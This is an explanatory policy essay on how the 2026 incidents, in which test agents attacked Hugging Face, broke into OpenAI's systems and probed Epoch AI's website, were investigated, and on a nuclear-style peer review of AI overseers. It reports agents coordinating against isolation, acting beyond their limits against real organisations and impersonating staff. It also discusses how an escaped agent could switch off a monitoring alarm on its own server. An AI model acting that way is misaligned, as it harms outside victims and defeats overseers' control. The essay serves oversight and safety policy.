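METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called for independent investigations soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility. It wanted outside researchers to lead the inquiries into the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At the end of July, OpenAI invited METR to investigate, but on narrower terms.

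Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI first gave them two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence they saw, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another and about 1,300 records of single agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers had no legal right to see any of it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.

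Three researchers working for six days had 18 person-days, a little over half of what the visiting nuclear reviewers had for Slovenia's single reactor. Each would have had to read about 72 very long records a day to cover everything on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation. His colleague Ajeya Cotra said the team understood how those agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the offices, so more time might well have changed the findings again. Wijk and Cotra spoke to the New York Times, whose article The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

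The researchers still found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The usual explanation had been that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, but they already had a way to produce those answers.

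OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from its last week. The review did not cover the agents' earlier activity during training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the outsiders had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

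OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but not the description of the scope and terms. METR wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In the nuclear reviews, the visiting teams had the final say over their own reports.

METR's researchers acknowledged another pressure in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the footnote is also direct evidence that depending on an invitation somewhat changes how investigators write.

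OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It covered the whole two months, though in less depth, and in it OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) mentions one such signal from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

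OpenAI also wrote that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its understanding of the incident. This is weaker than an independent finding because OpenAI wrote up the result. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The fullest available account of how well OpenAI had responded was OpenAI's own.

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thought outsiders could get better access. She pointed out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property.

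### The inquiries in Washington

American developers did not have to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told the New York Times that without a reporting requirement he could not know whether the OpenAI case was unprecedented. He wanted to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed law that would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

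On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI asking for documents by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his complaint that the outside researchers could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity. Hawley also alleged that OpenAI had known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. METR's report can't settle that, because the researchers did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.

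The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had stronger powers. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, another New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, said the agency was examining whether AI companies had broken laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably also look at harm from AI systems that had escaped control. The report's unnamed source said the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the inquiry did not begin as a response to the Hugging Face attack.

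In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that third parties would receive subpoenas later. If those third parties include testing contractors, the FTC could see how one faulty test affected four companies, which no single company's notice could show. But the FTC's legal question is whether companies harmed or misled consumers, while an engineer would ask whether the test environments were sound. The two inquiries might need quite different evidence.

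The United States had no AI regulator, so the FTC could not examine how one had supervised these tests. The government does have a testing body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which develops tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of them, a set of 600 chemistry questions.

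At a White House meeting in late September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that such evaluators have no uniform rules, less power than the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest. METR's footnote is an example of this weak position.

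### The European Commission's binding requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At that point the Commission depended on what the companies chose to share. On 2 August its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it used it within the month.

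Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported on 26 August 2026 that more than 30 companies had received legally binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a developer to produce its documentation and any further information needed to show that it complies. A developer can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other concerned copyright and training data, and had little to do with the incidents.

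The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny, citing a Euronews report, writes that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Unlike METR, which had to work with whatever OpenAI agreed to show, the AI Office could reject a company's account and demand more.

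That power may not cover these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to some legal experts, the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The models in both cases were under test, so the inquiry depends largely on that interpretation, which the companies could challenge in court.

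Punto Informatico also writes that the AI Office followed the advice of its panel of scientific experts, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and mentions a panel meeting on 9 October. Borak had reported the requests six weeks earlier, so any advice that led to them must have come before that meeting.

If the answers to its requests are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission also lists sanctions among the office's powers. Nobody reviewed how the office used its new powers, but there was little to review, because it had held them for only a few weeks when it sent its first requests.

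### The British institute investigates itself

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that some of the agents under test had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour excludes however long the agents had already been active.

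AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents acted outside their limits in 10 runs, or about 8%. Shepparton News reports 19 unsanctioned actions involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, the agent running on Mythos 5 took most of the actions, so that model's rate was probably higher than 8%. AISI had not expected anything so severe.

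This time the institute's own testing practice was in question. In a 35-page technical report, AISI listed five factors that might have contributed. Pinsent Masons describes some of them: the institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, had deliberately given the agents internet access, and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

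AISI published all this within a week, including some factors that were its own decisions. Britain's nuclear regulator had been similarly open about its missing flood margins, but foreign reviewers then examined its report. AISI ran the tests, investigated them and wrote the published account itself. A reviewer from another institute might have asked who approved the internet access, whether anyone watched the runs live, and whether other institutes used the same settings.

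Private testers had similar trouble. In October, during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether models act as people intend, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI itself published the report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which lists three events involving the company Trajectory Labs and states that the agents accessed no private data.

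### Did the institutes review one another?

The main inquiries differed most in what they could compel and what they made public:

| Investigator | Legal power | Evidence | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None needed for its own systems | Its internal records | Technical report, 26 August |
| METR and Redwood | None, worked by invitation | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 agent records | 91-page report, with some redactions by OpenAI |
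| Anthropic | None needed for its own tests | More than 141,000 test runs | Three cases of access to real systems |
| Senator Hawley | Written request | Asked OpenAI for documents | His letter of 9 September |
| FTC | Subpoenas under consumer protection law | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | No findings by mid-October |
| European Commission | Binding requests under the AI Act | Demanded information from the companies | Subjects of the requests |
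| AISI | None needed for its own tests | Its own test runs | Report and technical report, August |

Only AISI's inquiry dealt with how a public body had done its own work.

An international group that could organise a review already existed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice in testing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is dated 23 July, five days before the institute's security team noticed the unusual transfers.

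The network's members have also tested agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. The members were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in how particular models scored. This resembles WENRA's work on shared reference levels, but it is far from one institute inspecting another.

METR came closer to comparing companies. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, it published a risk report based on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR also works with AISI, belongs to a consortium attached to the American institute, and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. These ties would make it an obvious source of reviewers,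 but it might find judging those three bodies awkward.

A news search on 4 December 2026, covering reports published since 15 September, found no joint or cross-border review of the incidents by the network or anyone else. A single search could have missed a review that the institutes were keeping private.

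## Could a similar review follow a major AI incident?

European leaders could order the nuclear stress tests quickly because their countries already had most of what the tests needed. Governments had licensed every reactor and given regulators power over the operators, and the regulators already worked together in ENSREG and WENRA. The table compares eight of those conditions with AI in December 2026.

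| Nuclear power in 2011 | AI in December 2026 | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ordered a review within 14 days | EU leaders first discussed AI in depth after 115 days | No |
| Regulators had a list of licensed reactors | Few companies build the most advanced models, but nobody licenses them or lists their test environments | Partly |
| Operators had to answer their regulators | Developers must answer the EU's AI Office, but most national institutes depend on goodwill | In the EU |
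| Regulators had legal powers and trained staff | The AI Office has powers and the institutes have expertise, but many EU countries have no finished authority | Partly |
| WENRA published shared reference levels | The EU has a voluntary code, and the institutes have early guidance on testing | Barely |
| The Commission's scientific service ran the secretariat | The Commission would be under review itself | No |
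| Regulators could publish most findings | Many findings would help attackers | Partly |
| Neighbouring countries could suffer from an accident | Agents can reach computers in any country | Yes |

### Waiting for a mandate

The EU's leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, 115 days after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The talks centred on investment and infrastructure. The leaders also discussed international cooperation on safety, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), but the accounts of the meeting mention no review of the summer's incidents.

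Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia asked in a letter for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents, and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It also reports that a Hungarian paper from October proposed national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the paper's main idea, an EU team of experts who would work inside the development and testing of advanced models. According to 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), these experts could slow or stop a model they judged too risky. That would give them much more power than the nuclear reviewers, who could not order a plant to shut down.

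The United States and China were less receptive. In September, 20 countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI while the United States was rejecting regulation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, according to the Eunews opinion article *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). American politics may have shifted a little since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

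The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than Fukushima, so it is a poor guide to how leaders would react to something worse. Historians have found that a shock can briefly lead governments to consider a wider range of policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe how, from 1944 to 1951, great powers seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, a plan that failed. In 2011, EU leaders agreed to the stress tests in two weeks. They gave up much less than that plan would have required, because each country kept its own regulator and made its own decisions.

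### Who supervises what under the AI Act

In 2012 Europe had 17 national regulators doing the same job, so reviewers could compare them. The Commission's AI Office is the EU's only supervisor for general-purpose AI models, the kind involved in the 2026 incidents. According to Mondaq, the office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems, such as a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

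The AI Office is the AI overseer most like a nuclear regulator. It can order a developer to make corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and the Commission can restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But developers do not need a licence to train or test a model.

The office has already begun asking the kind of questions a stress test would include. Its first requests also went to several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Uuk reports that in November it asked how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor. The AI companies' answers go to the Commission, whereas the nuclear operators' answers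 in 2011 went into public national reports.

A reluctant developer could use the title of the AI Office's first letters to argue that it doesn't have to reply. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but also explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model.

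Reviewing the AI Office would reverse the roles of 2012, with national experts questioning the Commission. Finding suitable experts would be awkward. The office has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, but The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes the panel's task as supporting the office's enforcement, so its members would be judging work they had advised on. METR has a similar problem, because 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the AI Office has hired its researchers to help with supervision.

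### The 27 national authorities

National authorities look like better candidates for peer review, since every member state should have them. Each government had to name at least two by 2 August 2025: a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on systems in use. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

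By November, 16 governments had still not finished naming their authorities. Ten had made only provisional decisions, and the other six had named none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed these figures. All six had taken part in the nuclear peer review, and one of them, Hungary, wants an EU team with the power to stop dangerous models.

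Other countries may have too many authorities. The law firm CMS reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the EU's initial list includes about 2,000 of them. It warns of fragmentation, since regulators of banks, insurers and personal data may all share the work. Reviewers could compare countries only if each one first chose a lead authority.

Until the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, a thorough review would also mostly examine the authorities' plans. Help Net Security reports that the rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

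Governments could start with the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work under the Act. On 18 November its members compared experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to Uuk. ENSREG also began with meetings before it ran peer reviews. A review run by the AI Board could improve national supervision of recruitment tools or medical software. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which is the AI Office's responsibility if the Act applies to it at all.

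### Institutes with expertise and few powers

The other possible reviewers are the AI safety and security institutes. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls its members "technical organisations". All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces Britain's voluntary agreements with developers to commitments that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the institutes into independent national regulators that could enforce safety standards, but governments have mostly not done so.

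A peer review of the institutes' own work would not require legal power over any developer. A team from Japan or Canada, for example, would need the British institute's consent to examine its decisions before its July incident. This is probably the easiest AI review to organise, and it would cover at least one real incident.

The network also has a practical reason to want such a review. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests that members could recognise one another's safety evaluations instead of repeating them. An institute that relies on a foreign evaluation needs to know how carefully it was done. The article also warns that relying too much on partners could hurt members if diplomatic tensions end the cooperation.

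A lack of staff would limit an AI review more than a lack of goodwill. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that many international bodies already compete for the time of a small community of government AI safety experts. The nuclear regulators had the same problem with their 80 reviewers, even though they had far more people to draw on.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear power

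Most nuclear-inspired proposals for AI start from the IAEA. Its inspectors keep account of nuclear material, backed by seals, cameras and site visits, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that many scholars and practitioners have proposed a similar institution for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common criticisms of the idea:

- Critics object that countries do not agree on the danger. The paper replies that the main countries agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security.
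- Critics also doubt that inspectors can keep track of software, which is intangible.
- Some call the IAEA itself a failure. The paper replies that most assessments consider it successful, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

The objection that anyone with a model's files can copy them is serious for an agency that counts things, but it matters much less for peer review. The 2012 reviewers read reports and asked the people who had written them to justify their judgements, a method that works as well for a software test as for a flood wall.

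Hatz lists other objections to the comparison, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies do most of the development, and that AI advances quickly and unpredictably. She accepts many of these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because nuclear history also shows which policies would not work for AI.

The proposal closest to a standing international overseer in 2026 came from Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the need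 urgent but would not confirm that the board would exist. The proposal concerns models, but members of the Financial Stability Board also agree to undergo peer reviews of their own financial supervision. If Canada copied the peer reviews too, the new board could review AI overseers.

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish major safety incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, refused to sign. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that he refused because the recent incidents pointed mainly to engineering mistakes, not to an existential risk. If he is right, the case for peer review is stronger, because the nuclear reviewers were best at finding engineering mistakes.

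### Reasons to try

A shared method can expose a weakness that everyone has, as ENSREG's flood exercise did in 2012. If reviewers had asked every AI developer and institute the same questions, they would have had a good chance of spotting the testing fault that four companies shared in 2026.

Public comparison also gives outsiders evidence they can use to press for enforcement. After the count of missing national authorities came out in November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to take formal action against the governments concerned. The Commission has said it may open infringement proceedings when a state misses the deadline.

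The pressure may be weak, though. In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states with both authorities in place and six with neither. In November, the numbers were 11 and six. Different people made the two counts, so even this small improvement is uncertain.

### Reasons against

Peer review would require several national regulators that oversee similar companies, but few countries host companies that build the most advanced models. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* describes Mistral as the only European company near the frontier. The United States hosts most of the others but has no AI regulator that other countries could review.

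The nuclear review was also reciprocal, since a government that admitted foreign experts could send its own abroad. In an AI review, the American government would open its companies to foreign inspectors and get little to inspect in return. Europeans, Canadians and Australians would have as little power over those companies as Lithuania had over the Belarusian reactor next door.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for nuclear plants. In 2011 the EU assigned terrorism to a separate group and published most of the rest of the review. An AI accident may be a break-in, so a full account of how agents escaped could also serve as instructions. Hatz cites a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

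Another danger is that the companies would write the test. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to a request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the US government loosen antitrust rules so that developers could cooperate on safety. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he accuses a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "implement regulatory capture". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the matter. But campaigners made a similar complaint about the nuclear industry in 2011, and few people outside the developers know enough to draft a demanding specification.

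### A margin measured in minutes

A nuclear engineer can say that a wall stands half a metre above the design flood, but there is no agreed unit for how close a test environment is to letting an AI agent escape. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) draws on nuclear power and aviation for ways to set limits, because risk management for AI is still young. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models provides some common ground, but Meta has not signed it and X has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

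The nuclear method may still transfer, because it did not depend on probabilities. Here it is applied to an imaginary developer that tests agents in a closed network:

| Assumed failure (invented) | What still works | Time until staff stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Network block | Agents never get out |
| Network block | Automatic alarm, engineer on call | 20 minutes |
| Network block and alarm | Daily check of the logs | Up to 24 hours |
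| Network block, alarm and log check | A complaint from the victim | Unknown |

The cliff edge comes when the alarm fails, because 20 minutes then becomes a day. A reviewer might ask where the alarm software runs and learn that it shares a server with the agents. An agent that got through the network block could probably switch off the alarm too, so the 20-minute figure would be unreliable. Moving the alarm to a separate machine is cheap, like raising the generators' air intake at the riverside plant.

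The comparison with floods is imperfect because an agent, unlike water, may look for the alarm. The margin also shrinks as the number of agents grows. In 20 minutes, 700 agents, about as many as joined the Hugging Face attack, can do some 233 hours of work between them. Times like these would therefore let readers compare developers in the same month, but they would go out of date quickly.

### What happens in 412 days

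The nuclear exercise took 412 days from the accident to the endorsed peer review report. Reactors hardly changed in that time. Suppose instead that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days. After *t* days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/122):

| Stage of the nuclear exercise | Days after the accident | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' mandate | 14 | 1.1 times |
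| Agreed specification | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Operators' final reports | 234 | 3.8 times |
| National reports | 295 | 5.3 times |
| Endorsed peer review report | 412 | 10.4 times |

An agent that could do one day's work when the incident happened would be able to do about two working weeks' worth by the time the report came out 412 days later. This estimate depends heavily on how fast task length is assumed to double. Over the same period, it would grow a little under fourfold if it doubled every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubled every three. Task length is also only a rough measure of danger, because a model can get better at long tasks without becoming more likely to break out.

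A review that began on 21 July 2026 and followed the nuclear timetable would have ended on 6 September 2027. Its findings about particular models would probably have been mainly of historical interest, because the developers would have replaced those models by then.

### Reviewing procedures instead of models

One remedy is to review procedures, which change more slowly than models. Developers replace their models every few months, but staff may follow the same procedures for years when approving internet access, monitoring logs and contacting victims. The fault at the testing contractor was in the test, regardless of which model was tested, so a review of procedures could have found it without running any model.

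*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how auditors can check the way an organisation assesses risks and prepares for emergencies. They can also examine its *safety culture*, meaning roughly whether staff understand the risks and feel able to raise them, as the IAEA already does on visits to nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Such rules could cover a company's conduct during testing, where the reach of the AI Act is disputed. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which uses nuclear power as one of its examples, recommends compulsory reporting only for incidents after deployment, so it would have missed the July attack.

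Procedures can look better on paper than they are, and the EU's review of ageing reactors had this weakness because it relied mostly on documents. In AI, a procedure that was adequate for last year's agents may also fail with this year's. Reviewers could test procedures at little expense by releasing a harmless agent that tries to leave the test environment and timing how long the staff take to stop it.

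Overseers would also save time by agreeing on the questions for an AI review before the next incident. Regulators took about two months to agree on the specification for the nuclear stress tests.

### An illustration: a review in 120 days

The following scenario is invented to make the proposal concrete enough to criticise. Eight members of the institutes' network, including the EU's AI Office, agree to take part, and the American institute stays out. Any two participants can start a review if an AI system breaks into computers in more than one country.

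| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two overseers announce the review |
| 10 | All eight adopt the specification they prepared earlier, with questions about the incident added |
| 40 | Developers and testing contractors report what would happen if each barrier failed |
| 60 | Each overseer publishes its check of those reports, and an account of its own testing |
| 60–105 | Reviewers from the other overseers send written questions, then visit |
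| 120 | The reviewers publish their report |
| 180 | Each overseer publishes an action plan with dates |

At the pace assumed above, task length would double between the announcement and the report. The AI Office could use its legal powers to get answers from companies that sell models in the EU, including American companies. The other seven might have to rely on invitations, so every report would state which answers a developer gave voluntarily and which questions it refused to answer.

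Each overseer would lend five people, for a total of 40 reviewers. Each overseer would also host a team of five for five days. The visits would total 200 person-days, compared with the 18 that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. During each visit, the team would run the escape drill at one developer or contractor, or in the overseer's own test environment.

The rules would correct some weaknesses of 2012. Nobody could review their own country, or a developer they had worked for in the past two years. The host could object to a reviewer only by publicly identifying a conflict of interest. Reviewers who disagreed would publish both opinions instead of seeking wording everyone could accept. An organisation outside the review, such as the OECD, would provide the secretariat, because the Commission could not be neutral in organising a review of its own office.

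The reviewers would publish every question and answer and name the countries that asked and replied. They could withhold details useful to an attacker for up to 90 days while the developer made repairs, but would have to list what they had withheld. They would also publish the drill times for each site, though governments might resist that because the EU's 2014 nuclear law discourages rankings.

The action plan for the imaginary developer with the badly placed alarm would set a date for moving the alarm to a separate machine. Six months after the report, a different team would release another harmless agent without warning and time the response again.
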